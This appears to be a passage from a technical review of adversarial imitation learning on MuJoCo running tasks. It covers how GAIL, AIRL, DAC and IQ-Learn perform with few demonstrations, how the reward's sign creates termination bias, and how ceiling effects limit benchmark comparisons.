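The effect can be stated formally for problems with a finite number of states |S|, episodes of H steps and m complete demonstrations. In general, the gap between the expert's return and the cloned policy's can grow in proportion to |S|H²/m. With deterministic transitions, it grows at most in proportion to |S|H/m, which is 1,000 times smaller for a 1,000-step episode. The number of states matters in this case only because the starting state is random, so the gap shrinks further if there are few possible starting states.

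This does not prove that cloning will work on Hopper, because a neural network never reproduces the recorded actions exactly and the starting pose varies a little. The results with weight decay suggest, though, that the running tasks tolerate errors of this size.

With thinned data, the policy may learn the right action for the first kept state, but that action leads straight to one of the 19 states that the researcher deleted, where the policy has no expert action to copy.

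The robots' repetitive movement probably helps as well. A running robot repeats roughly the same stride, and because the observation omits horizontal position, each stride produces almost the same observations as the last. A complete trajectory therefore contains many near-copies of each moment in the stride, and even a thinned trajectory can cover the stride well. For example, if a stride takes 13 timesteps, 13 successive pairs taken 20 timesteps apart cover every point in the stride.

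If a stride takes exactly ten timesteps, however, every pair kept from a trajectory shows the same moment of the stride. The learner sees other moments only because the random starting point differs between trajectories. The robot also gets up to speed only once per trajectory, so a thinned trajectory may contain just one or two pairs from that phase. A cloned policy then has the least data on the start of every episode.

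### A theory of few demonstrations

Adversarial methods can match the expert from one trajectory even when behavioral cloning cannot. Older theory does not explain this, because its guarantees are useful only when there are more demonstrations than states. Xu and colleagues, who also wrote *Rethinking ValueDice*, looked for a better explanation.

They first trained cloning and an adversarial learner on one Hopper trajectory each and varied the episode length. The adversarial learner was a version of DAC that measures the difference between learner and expert as in the two-step example. The table shows how far each method's mean return over five runs fell short of the expert's. A negative number means the method beat the expert.

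| Steps per episode | Expert's return | Cloning's shortfall | Adversarial learner's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 1534 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3202 | 2543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6497 | 6241 | −32 |

In 100-step episodes, cloning lost about 1% of the expert's return and did slightly better than the adversarial learner. In 2,000-step episodes, cloning lost 96%, while the adversarial learner's shortfall did not grow with episode length. Even with ten trajectories, cloning lost 44% in 1,000-step episodes.

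These figures are hard to reconcile with *Rethinking ValueDice*, where cloning nearly matched the expert from one complete trajectory. The two experiments used different experts, which may explain the gap. Thinned data could also explain it, but the experimental details that Xu and colleagues list for Hopper do not mention thinning. The conflict is a reason not to treat either cloning result as settled.

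Xu and colleagues then built a simplified model of the running tasks, a larger version of the two-step world. In a good state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a random good state. Any other action gives no reward and leads to a bad state for the rest of the episode, much as a fall ends an episode in Hopper. They proved that in any such model the adversarial learner loses at most about one step's reward, however long the episode is and however few demonstrations it receives.

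The proof works backwards from the last step. A wrong action before then puts the learner in a bad state for all later steps. The demonstrations never visit that state, so taking the expert's action always makes the mismatch smaller. The last step lacks this guidance because nothing comes after it, so the learner can still go wrong there. In a test world with 20 states and 1,000 steps, one demonstration left cloning 998.87 short of the expert's 1,000 and the adversarial learner 0.71 short.

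In the same test, the single demonstration gave an estimate of how often the expert visits each state that was off by 1,895 out of a maximum of 2,000. The learner still succeeded because it only had to learn which actions avoid the bad state.

The model fits Hopper and Walker2d better than HalfCheetah, where falling does not end the episode and the robot can keep running after a mistake. Yet GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with four thinned trajectories, so fatal mistakes cannot be the only reason adversarial methods need so little data. The model is also harsher than Hopper, where a slightly wrong torque does not usually make the robot fall.

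### Learning from a hundred pairs or fewer

Jung, Lee and Yoon (2024) reduced the data further in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, giving each learner 100 state-action pairs, a tenth of the number in a complete trajectory. They drew the pairs independently from the expert's behaviour, so the pairs could come from 100 unrelated moments.

The method adds two training exercises to GAIL. In one, a network learns to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. In the other, the program swaps some of the numbers in one state-action pair with those from another, and the network learns to give the original and altered pairs similar descriptions. Both exercises use the learner's own experience, so they need no extra demonstrations. The discriminator then works on these descriptions instead of the raw states and actions.

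The table shows mean returns over three runs. The last three columns are for the paper's method, with different numbers of expert pairs. The other methods had 100 pairs.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | New method, 100 pairs | 20 pairs | 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4787 | 932 | 4198 | 3923 | 4555 | 4286 | 2856 |
| HalfCheetah | 5455 | 1875 | 2035 | −214 | 5416 | 5382 | 2788 |
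| Walker2d | 3685 | 536 | 3513 | 910 | 3528 | 3413 | 3023 |

With 20 pairs, the new method reached at least 89% of the expert's return on all three tasks. It became unreliable with 10 pairs, especially on HalfCheetah.

Jung and colleagues report a 39% improvement over existing adversarial methods, measured as the gain in average return over GAIL. About nine tenths of that gain comes from HalfCheetah, where GAIL's score is uncertain because its standard error over the three runs was larger than its mean. On Walker2d, the difference from GAIL is less than half a percent. Plain GAIL, published eight years earlier, had already reached 88% of the expert's return on Ant and 95% on Walker2d from 100 pairs.

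These methods use few expert pairs, but the learner still needs a lot of practice. With the settings that Jung and colleagues list, it collects 5,000 pairs of its own per round for 5,000 rounds on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, or 25 million pairs on each task. On Ant it collects 40 million.

Recent work still tests on thinned data. Yang and colleagues, whose method uses the expert's states but not its actions, kept one in ten pairs of successive states. Their average score over the four running tasks fell from 99 to 96, where 100 is about the expert's level, and they conclude that thinning does not affect their method. The largest drop was on Ant, from 91 to 83, but scores on that task varied about as much between runs. On the same thinned data, an older adversarial method averaged 85, and IQ-Learn, which learns a reward without a discriminator, averaged 20. The comparison includes no score for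 IQ-Learn on complete trajectories, so its failure may have nothing to do with thinning.

Other researchers have used more demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives its learners 64 trajectories per task, or 64,000 pairs if the trajectories are complete. It compares cloning, GAIL and a newer adversarial method, OPT-AIL, with a method that learns its own model of the robot's dynamics. The model-based method's returns were clearly higher only on Humanoid. On Hopper and Walker2d they were comparable to the best of the others. Its main advantage on these two simpler robots was that it needed less practice. On Hopper, it reached its best performance after about 60,000 simulator steps, compared with 210,000 for OPT-AIL.

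### What success with so little data shows

The adversarial learner's success with 20 pairs is some evidence that the method makes good use of practice in the environment, which cloning does not get. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, cloning reached between 15% and 34% of the expert's return with five times as much data.

Twenty snapshots can give the learner a target, though they can't describe in detail how to run. Each one shows the robot's height, joint angles and forward speed. Almost everything the true reward depends on is visible in a single snapshot, and the learner can use the simulator to work out how to reach that state and stay in it. This is true of the running tasks but not of many others.

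Xu and colleagues also built a task in which practice does not help. It has 100 states, and an episode stays in its starting state whatever the learner does. Only the expert's action earns a reward. A mistake loses a point but does not change the later states, so it cannot be detected from them. With one demonstration and 1,000 steps, the adversarial learner fell 495 short of the expert's 1,000, and with 100 demonstrations it was still 180 short. A cloned policy that copied the expert in every state it had seen and guessed in the others would, by calculation, fall 495 short with one demonstration and about 183 short with 100, so the adversarial learner no longer had an advantage.

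Li and colleagues recommend new benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states, which would remove the conditions that let cloning succeed from one complete trajectory. These benchmarks might not be much harder for adversarial methods, though. In Xu and colleagues' 20-state world, which already has random transitions and 19 equally likely starting states, the adversarial learner came within one point of the expert with a single demonstration. A harder test for adversarial methods would need tasks in which mistakes lower the score without taking the robot anywhere the expert would not go.

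## How much of a score comes from staying upright rather than from imitation?

In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a fall ends the episode and the learner gets no more reward. GAIL's reward is always positive, so its learner can get more just by not falling, whatever the expert did. The true reward also includes a bonus for every upright step, so staying upright raises the learner's score even without imitation.

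This is a form of termination bias, a tendency to lengthen or shorten episodes that comes from the reward formula rather than the demonstrations.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Researchers mostly use one of three formulas to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive. A common alternative, log D, is always negative. AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

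Suppose one hopper falls after 50 steps and another stays up for all 1,000, and the discriminator's output, D, has the same value at every step for both. Judged by D, they imitate equally well. The table shows the total reward each one earns.

| D at every step | Steps before the end | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | −115 | −110 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 105 | −2,303 | −2,197 |
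| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | −35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 693 | −693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 115 | −5 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,303 | −105 | 2,197 |

A hopper that stays up always earns more than one that falls if the reward is −log(1 − D), and always earns less if it is log D, so with log D the learner does best by falling over at once. With AIRL's formula, either hopper can earn more, depending on D. Discounting later rewards makes the totals smaller but doesn't change which hopper earns more.

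The problem comes from the zero reward assigned after a fall. This is harmless when a program learns from the true reward, because a fallen robot does earn nothing. In adversarial imitation, however, zero is the lowest possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the highest possible under log D.

### What standing still is worth

A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 1,000 in upright bonuses and loses at most 3 to the control cost. On the scale of Ho and Ermon's experiment, its normalised score is (1000 − 14.47) / (3571.38 − 14.47), or 0.28. Their cloned policy also scored 0.28 when trained on 11 trajectories. A hopper that ran exactly like the expert but fell after 280 steps would score about the same, so you can't tell from the score alone which of these a policy has learned.

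A motionless ant would score about 0.25 and a motionless walker about 0.15. HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying upright, so a motionless cheetah has a return of zero. Its normalised score is 0.06 rather than zero only because the random policy's return is negative.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well a learner could score from the bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action in Hopper, so the learner earned 0.69 per step until it fell. Without demonstrations or a trained discriminator, it reached a return of about 1,000, which is what a hopper would collect by standing still. They put this at roughly a third of the expert's performance, and it was better than behavioural cloning.

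The same experiment would teach a learner nothing in HalfCheetah. Every episode there lasts 1,000 steps, so every policy would earn 693.

### How absorbing states correct the bias

The positive reward does harm in tasks where the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal, while another policy goes back to the start once before finishing and so collects the positive reward on more steps.

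A fully trained discriminator would give D = 1/2 for the move from start to middle, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. The rewards are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice. (The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but the conclusion is the same.)

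With AIRL's formula, most rewards are negative early in training, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's and D is therefore low. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that learners then commonly end episodes early, which avoids further penalties.

Their method, DAC, replaces the fixed zero with a learned reward for an absorbing state, an artificial state that the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves. It works as follows:

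1. Add one number to every observation. It is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0.
2. When an episode ends in a terminal state such as a fall, record a step into the absorbing state, followed by a step from the absorbing state to itself. Do this for the expert's recordings as well as the learner's.
3. Train the discriminator on these extra steps along with the rest.
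4. Use the discriminator's output to give the absorbing state a reward, as for any other state.
5. Count that reward for all later time when estimating the value of the last action before the end.

The return from the final step T onwards is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_abs) / (1 − γ)

where s_abs is the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues tried putting this sum directly into the training but found it much less stable than letting the learner estimate the value step by step.

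Suppose the expert never falls and the discriminator assigns D = 0.1 to the absorbing state. Under −log(1 − D), a fallen hopper now receives 0.105 per step indefinitely, the same as an upright one whose movements also get D = 0.1. Under log D, the penalties now continue after a fall and add −228 to the return at a discount factor of 0.99. In both cases, the learner has to raise D to increase its return, because changing the length of the episode is no longer enough.

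Kostrikov and colleagues compared DAC with GAIL and behavioral cloning on the running tasks, using four thinned expert trajectories and ten random seeds. DAC needed about a tenth as many simulator steps as GAIL on average, and it was ahead on every task within the first million steps. Most of this speedup probably comes from DAC's other changes, which are reusing stored experience and training the policy with a different algorithm, TD3, so the comparison is not good evidence for absorbing states.

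A better test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The learner failed completely when it used −log(1 − D) as the reward with no absorbing state, while DAC learned the tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues also ran AIRL's discriminator with and without the learned absorbing-state reward, and concluded that AIRL needs this reward too to avoid ending episodes early.

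### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, proposed a simpler remedy, which is to leave out the absorbing state and give GAIL a "neutral" reward that can be positive or negative. Their formula is log D − log(1 − D), which AIRL already used.

Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator and a task that ends when the learner reaches a goal. Just before the goal, the learner can finish and earn a reward of R, or delay by alternating between wrong actions and expert ones. If wrong actions earn 0, delaying gives a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and researchers normally use values close to 1. If wrong actions earn −R, each one cancels the gain from an expert action, so delaying is never better.

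This doesn't settle what happens early in training, when an imperfect discriminator can give a negative reward to nearly everything the learner does. Kostrikov and colleagues had reported that problem with the same formula.

Jena and colleagues tested the rewards on five small grid worlds in which the learner had to reach a goal or open doors. In the first two, Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only if the learner succeeds. In the other three, it can also end early if the learner fails, for example by opening the wrong door. The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded, over three random seeds. The two constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5.

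| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

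Using its usual reward, GAIL almost never succeeded, even with 1,000 demonstrations. A learner given a constant penalty and no demonstrations solved the Empty world every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. In GoToDoor, which has four doors, the constant penalty made the learner go to the nearest door, which was sometimes the right one.

DAC did badly in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to its use of one absorbing state for every kind of ending, so that opening the wrong door leads to the same later reward as opening the right one. But they wrote their own version of DAC without the stored experience, so its scores may not reflect the original method. The neutral reward's lead over log D is also small for an experiment with three seeds.

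### The same learner with different rewards

None of those grid worlds rewards the learner for surviving. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang and Li (2021) tested eight reward formulas on the running tasks, using GAIL with five expert trajectories and five random seeds. The table gives normalised scores for five of the formulas.

| Reward | Range | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
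|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | above 0 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| D | 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| exp(D) | 1 to 2.72 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 |
| log D | below 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

With all five reward formulas, the robot outscores the expert on HalfCheetah, where a fall doesn't end the episode. On the other three tasks, changing only the formula gives results that range from better than the expert to no better than random. The negative and neutral rewards have the same scores to three decimal places on each of these tasks, which suggests that the robot learned to fall over immediately with both.

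The reward exp(D) is always positive, but it gives the learner relatively little extra for imitating well, because the learner earns between 1 and 2.72 for every upright step. Wang and Li suspect that such a high minimum reward harms early learning.

They conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than previously thought, and that their results conflict with those of Kostrikov and colleagues. But Hopper, Walker2d and Ant all reward the robot for staying upright, so survival bias should help on these tasks, and the results are what we would expect if Kostrikov and colleagues' diagnosis is right.

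The neutral reward's failure also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. On a two-legged walking task outside MuJoCo, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO, a successor to TRPO, and very well with TD3. This comparison did not include DAC, and a large study at Google found that the positive reward's advantage disappeared once the learner used absorbing states.

Two programs that both implement GAIL can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two test environments where the learner can either keep moving between two states for ten steps or leave early. The reward for each step is 1 in the first environment, so staying is best, and −1 in the second, so leaving is best.

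They ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert when staying was best and did worse than random when leaving was best. The third, from code by Justin Fu, AIRL's first author, did the reverse. If Fu and colleagues used the same code for the GAIL baseline in their AIRL paper, the bias may have lowered that baseline's score on Ant.

### Fixed-length versions of the tasks

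Even with absorbing states, the learner can still get some information from a fall. Whoever chose the limits at which a hopper's episode ends knew that the hopper should stay upright, so the ending of an episode carries information about the true reward that is not in the demonstrations. With absorbing states, the discriminator can pick up this information from a single number in the observation.

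According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods, absorbing states only let different methods exploit the information leaked by episode length equally. In simple tasks such as balancing a pole, a learner needs only the sign of the reward to succeed. The library therefore blocks training GAIL or AIRL by default on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and cannot use the length of an episode. *imitation* (2022), the paper describing the library, also warns that variable-length episodes have confounded earlier evaluations.

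The documentation allows an exception when the ending is trivial and the behaviour is complex, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The case for an exception is weaker for Hopper, because staying upright is a large part of the task.

The library's developers recommend a companion set of tasks called seals, in which every episode has the same length, even if the robot falls. The observations also include everything needed to compute the reward, according to the *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020). For the running robots, this presumably means adding the horizontal position that Gym leaves out.

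The imitation library's *Benchmark Summary* reports scores on these tasks. The table gives the mean normalised score over ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.41 |
| Hopper | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.37 |
| Walker2d | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.26 |

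GAIL stays close to the expert on all four tasks, so it does not depend on episodes ending early to work. But behavioral cloning does nearly as well, which means the demonstrations were good enough that the test hardly separates the two methods.

The experts are also much weaker than Ho and Ermon's. Calculated from the raw and normalised scores, the HalfCheetah expert's return is about 1,670, compared with 4,463 in 2016, and the Hopper expert's is only about 204. Under the original reward, a hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps would get a return five times as high. Either this expert barely hops or the seals version uses a different reward, and either way a score of 0.92 is weak evidence that AIRL has learned to run.

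### Which results the bias affects

On HalfCheetah, episode length played no part in GAIL's large lead over behavioral cloning in Ho and Ermon's experiment. AIRL's failure on the same task in Jung and colleagues' experiment must also have another cause.

GAIL's near-expert scores on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant are also mostly evidence of imitation. Staying upright accounts for at most about a quarter of the scoring scale on these tasks, and the rest requires running forward, which a constant reward does not encourage. The bias toward staying upright may still have helped GAIL reach those scores from so few demonstrations, because a learner that stays up gets more practice at running in each episode.

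Comparisons between methods whose rewards have different signs are the least reliable. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, AIRL's return on Walker2d was about a quarter of GAIL's. Termination bias could explain some of that difference, but probably not all, since AIRL also scored about half as much as GAIL on the fixed-length version of Walker2d.

The bias also makes GAIL and cloning harder to compare on the three tasks where a fall ends the episode, because only GAIL benefits from that rule. For these tasks, standing still would be a more informative zero point than a random policy. On that scale, cloning's score on Hopper with 11 trajectories drops from 0.28 to 0.01, while GAIL's score on Ant with four trajectories drops only from 0.76 to 0.68.

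## What can a benchmark show once methods match the expert?

GAIL scored close to 1 on most of the running tasks in 2016, and many later methods do the same. Because of this ceiling effect, the scores bunch together at the top of the scale and no longer show which method is better. If one method averages 0.99 on Hopper and another 1.01, their final returns give no reason to prefer either.

### Why the expert's return is a ceiling

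The ceiling at the expert's return comes from the goal of imitation, since a learner that copies the expert exactly gets the same return and the demonstrations contain no example of anything faster. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, imitation learners are not generally meant to outperform the expert. The true reward sets no limit near that level, because a faster robot earns more. D4RL's HalfCheetah expert, for example, earns almost three times as much as Ho and Ermon's.

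A learner that scores 1.10 is as far from the expert's return as one that scores 0.90, so a score slightly above 1 is not a sign of better imitation. The excess is often due to chance, since both returns are averages over a limited number of episodes. If it persists over many runs, the learner must be doing something different from the expert that happens to earn more of the true reward, such as choosing its actions with less randomness.

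The ceiling also depends on which demonstrations the learner gets. Yang and colleagues used one D4RL trajectory for each task. On D4RL's scale, where 100 is a fixed expert return, these trajectories scored 113 on Hopper, 88 on HalfCheetah, 107 on Walker2d and 117 on Ant. A perfect copy of the HalfCheetah demonstration would therefore score only 88. On Ant, their method scored 91, which is 9 points below the expert return but 26 below the demonstration it had to copy.

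### AIRL's comparison with GAIL

Fu and colleagues encountered a ceiling effect in 2017, when they compared AIRL with GAIL on four tasks. They gave each method 50 demonstrations from a TRPO expert and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs. The table gives mean returns, with normalised scores in brackets. Swimmer is a simulated swimming robot.

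| Task | Random | Expert | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −655 | −180 | −262 (0.83) | −226 (0.90) | −205 (0.95) | −222 (0.91) |
| Ant | −108 | 1538 | 461 (0.35) | 1359 (0.89) | 1239 (0.82) | 1089 (0.73) |
| Swimmer | −12 | 141 | −11 (0.01) | 140 (0.99) | 139 (0.99) | 136 (0.97) |
| HalfCheetah | −988 | 1811 | −671 (0.11) | 1643 (0.94) | 1840 (1.01) | 892 (0.67) |

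Fu and colleagues call the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible and write that there is "little room for improvement". There was little room on Swimmer, but on Ant, GAIL could still have gained about a tenth of the scale and AIRL almost a fifth. GAIL led by 0.07 on Ant and AIRL by the same amount on HalfCheetah, but the results don't include the spread between runs, so either lead could be due to chance.

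The near-tie was still informative, because Fu and colleagues wanted to know whether a method that also recovers a reward must imitate less well, as many researchers had believed. The test also showed that GAN-GCL failed on every task except Pendulum. Fu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by a discriminator trained on whole trajectories.

The last column gives results for a version of AIRL whose learned reward depends only on the state, not on the action. It did worse than ordinary AIRL on all four tasks and lost a third of the scale on HalfCheetah. Yet its reward worked best when Fu and colleagues changed the robot's body. A researcher who chose between the two versions by their returns on the unchanged tasks would have rejected the more useful reward.

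On their project page, Fu and colleagues extend their "testing on your training set" criticism to the usual evaluation of inverse reinforcement learning as a whole. For example, a return measured in a laboratory doesn't show how well a reward learned there would work in a home.

### IQ-Learn's results from one trajectory

Reducing the number of demonstrations left room for improvement again. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gave each learner a single expert trajectory and reported returns close to the expert's on all four running tasks and Humanoid.

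IQ-Learn does without a discriminator. It learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping the policy random. When there are only a few possible actions, everything else follows from Q:

- The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions.
- The policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
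- The learned reward for a step is r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

If two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, for example, then V is 2.31 and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Training looks for the Q that maximises

average over the expert's steps of (r − r²/4α) − (1 − γ) × average of V over starting states

The r term raises the reward on the expert's steps. The squared term keeps that reward from growing without limit, and the constant α sets how strongly it does so. The last term lowers the total reward that the learner's own policy can collect, so the expert's steps get higher rewards than the learner's. The running tasks have infinitely many possible actions, so Garg and colleagues use soft actor-critic to train a separate policy that approximates the policy defined by Q.

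The table gives their mean returns.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3253 | 3305 | 3312 | 3546 | 3533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3080 | 4081 | 3836 | 5077 | 5098 |
| Walker | 4014 | 4108 | 3843 | 5134 | 5275 |
| Ant | 2299 | 1438 | 1806 | 4363 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5227 | 5313 |

On Hopper, all four methods reached at least 92% of the expert's return, so the test hardly separates them. On Humanoid, IQ-Learn reached 98% and none of the others exceeded 12%. Garg and colleagues also tested on Atari games, where they report that GAIL and ValueDICE did little better than random after a million steps.

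The size of IQ-Learn's lead depends on how well the older methods performed. GAIL reached only 49% of the expert's return on Ant in this comparison, but 88% in Jung and colleagues' experiment, using 100 state-action pairs. There is less reason to doubt IQ-Learn's own scores, because they are close to the expert's on every task. IQ-Learn scored between 93% and 100% on the four running tasks from one trajectory, so a new method could gain at most a few percent unless it used even less data.

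Returns don't show how closely a learned reward matches the true one or how easily it can be reused elsewhere. Garg and colleagues compared the two rewards on Hopper and found a correlation of 0.99. They acknowledge that the learned reward depends on the robot's dynamics, which makes it hard to reuse.

### Counting simulator steps

When methods reach equal final returns, researchers often compare how much interaction with the environment each one needs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (October 2025) makes this comparison with 64 expert trajectories and three random seeds. It compares its model-based method, MB-AIL, with older methods that don't learn the robot's dynamics. OPT-AIL did best among those older methods.

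| Task | Expert | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3609 | 3212 | 3439 ± 21 | 3451 ± 16 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4637 | 3777 | 4238 ± 39 | 4170 ± 48 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5885 | 1614 | 2014 ± 342 | 5816 ± 15 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

On Hopper, MB-AIL's return is 13 points higher than OPT-AIL's, a difference of about a third of a percent of the expert's return. If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, a researcher would need about 33 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. On Walker2d, OPT-AIL's return is slightly higher. The step counts differ much more, by a factor of 3.5 on Hopper and 2.7 on Walker2d.

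These counts show how many steps each method needed to reach its own best performance, which can differ between methods. On Humanoid, OPT-AIL reached 34% of the expert's return after 220,000 steps, while MB-AIL reached 99% after 90,000. Counting the steps to a fixed return, such as 90% of the expert's, would make the counts comparable, though OPT-AIL would have no figure for Humanoid because it never reached that level.

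MuJoCo steps take little compute, so saving 150,000 of them matters little in itself. The count matters more as a guide to physical robots, which have to practise in real time and wear out. For a robot like Hopper, 210,000 steps would take 28 minutes and 60,000 would take 8. The 25 million steps that Ho and Ermon gave GAIL would take about 56 hours. By this measure, most of the practical gain came before MB-AIL.

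The length of training can also determine the final score. GAIL reached 27% of the expert's return on Humanoid in this comparison, but in 2016 it slightly exceeded the expert with 80 thinned demonstrations and 75 million steps, most likely because it trained for much longer. Differences between these methods on Humanoid may therefore mainly reflect how fast they learn. The comparison also leaves out IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues had already used to reach 98% of the expert's return on Humanoid with one trajectory.

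### Learning curves and harder versions

Other recent papers plot the return throughout training, which shows how fast and how steadily a method learns. Yang and colleagues do this for the four running tasks and also report final scores. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) plots return against simulator steps on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, for a new method and six earlier ones, including cloning and IQ-Learn.

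A curve can hide instability if it leaves out the bad episodes. *RIZE* (2025) compares a new method with IQ-Learn and two others on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, using three and ten trajectories and five seeds. Its main plot shows only the top 25% of episode returns, to judge whether a method converges to the expert's level. The plot therefore shows each method at its best. A learner that matched the expert in a quarter of its episodes and scored 0 in the rest would look perfect on this plot, although its mean score would be a quarter of the expert's.

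Some researchers keep the same robots but make the problem harder by restricting more than the amount of expert data. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) also removes access to the simulator and the expert's actions. Its learner sees only the states from one expert episode and a large pool of unlabelled recordings, in which 200, 30 or none of the trajectories come from an expert. Varying the difficulty this way is more useful than testing a single setting, because a method that reaches the ceiling with 200 expert trajectories may fall well short with none.

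*ConTraIRL* (2026) tests learners in a setting where repeating the demonstrated behaviour isn't enough for a high return. It learns a reward on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Swimmer under several combinations of robot dynamics and goals. It then trains a policy on that reward under a combination absent from the training data, and scores the policy by the true reward.

### Does an equal return mean an equal method?

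Two policies with the same return need not behave alike, because one number can't describe everything a robot does in 1,000 steps.

Suppose one cheetah runs at 5.0 metres per second and loses 0.5 per step to the control cost, while another runs at 4.6 metres per second and loses 0.1. Both earn 4.5 per step, for a return of 4,500, but the faster one uses close to its maximum torque throughout and finishes 20 metres ahead. If the expert moves like the slower cheetah, only the slower one is a good imitation, even though both have the same return.

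Policies with the same mean return can also differ in reliability. A hopper that earns 3,240 in every episode has the same average as one that earns 3,600 in nine episodes out of ten and falls immediately in the tenth. The spread between episodes would show this difference, but many results tables leave it out or give only the spread between training runs. Neither kind of spread shows what happens if someone pushes the robot or starts it in an unusual pose.

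Researchers would have to compare the movements themselves to measure how closely a policy matches the expert. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark with humanoid, muscle-driven and four-legged bodies, has a training reward that compares the learner's movement with recorded human movement. It uses joint positions and velocities, along with the position, orientation and velocity of marked points on the body. A researcher could compute the same differences for Hopper and report them next to the return. The benchmark's guidance recommends GAIL when exact frame-by-frame tracking is unnecessary, so a GAIL policy might do well on return but match the expert's movements less closely.

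Methods that tie on an easy task can also perform very differently on a harder one. OPT-AIL and MB-AIL are level on Hopper, but MB-AIL's return on Humanoid is almost three times as high. In a large study at Google, the choice of penalty used to stop the discriminator overfitting barely mattered on the four running tasks. The ceiling may help explain this result, because a penalty that improves imitation can't raise the score much if the score is already near 1.

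### The running tasks as a cheap check

The locomotion tasks are still useful for finding bugs. A working implementation of GAIL can reach the expert's level on them, so a new one that stays near 0 despite plenty of data and training probably has a bug or a poorly chosen hyperparameter. Checking this on Hopper takes far less computation than on Humanoid. A failure on these tasks is more informative than a success, because many different methods succeed.

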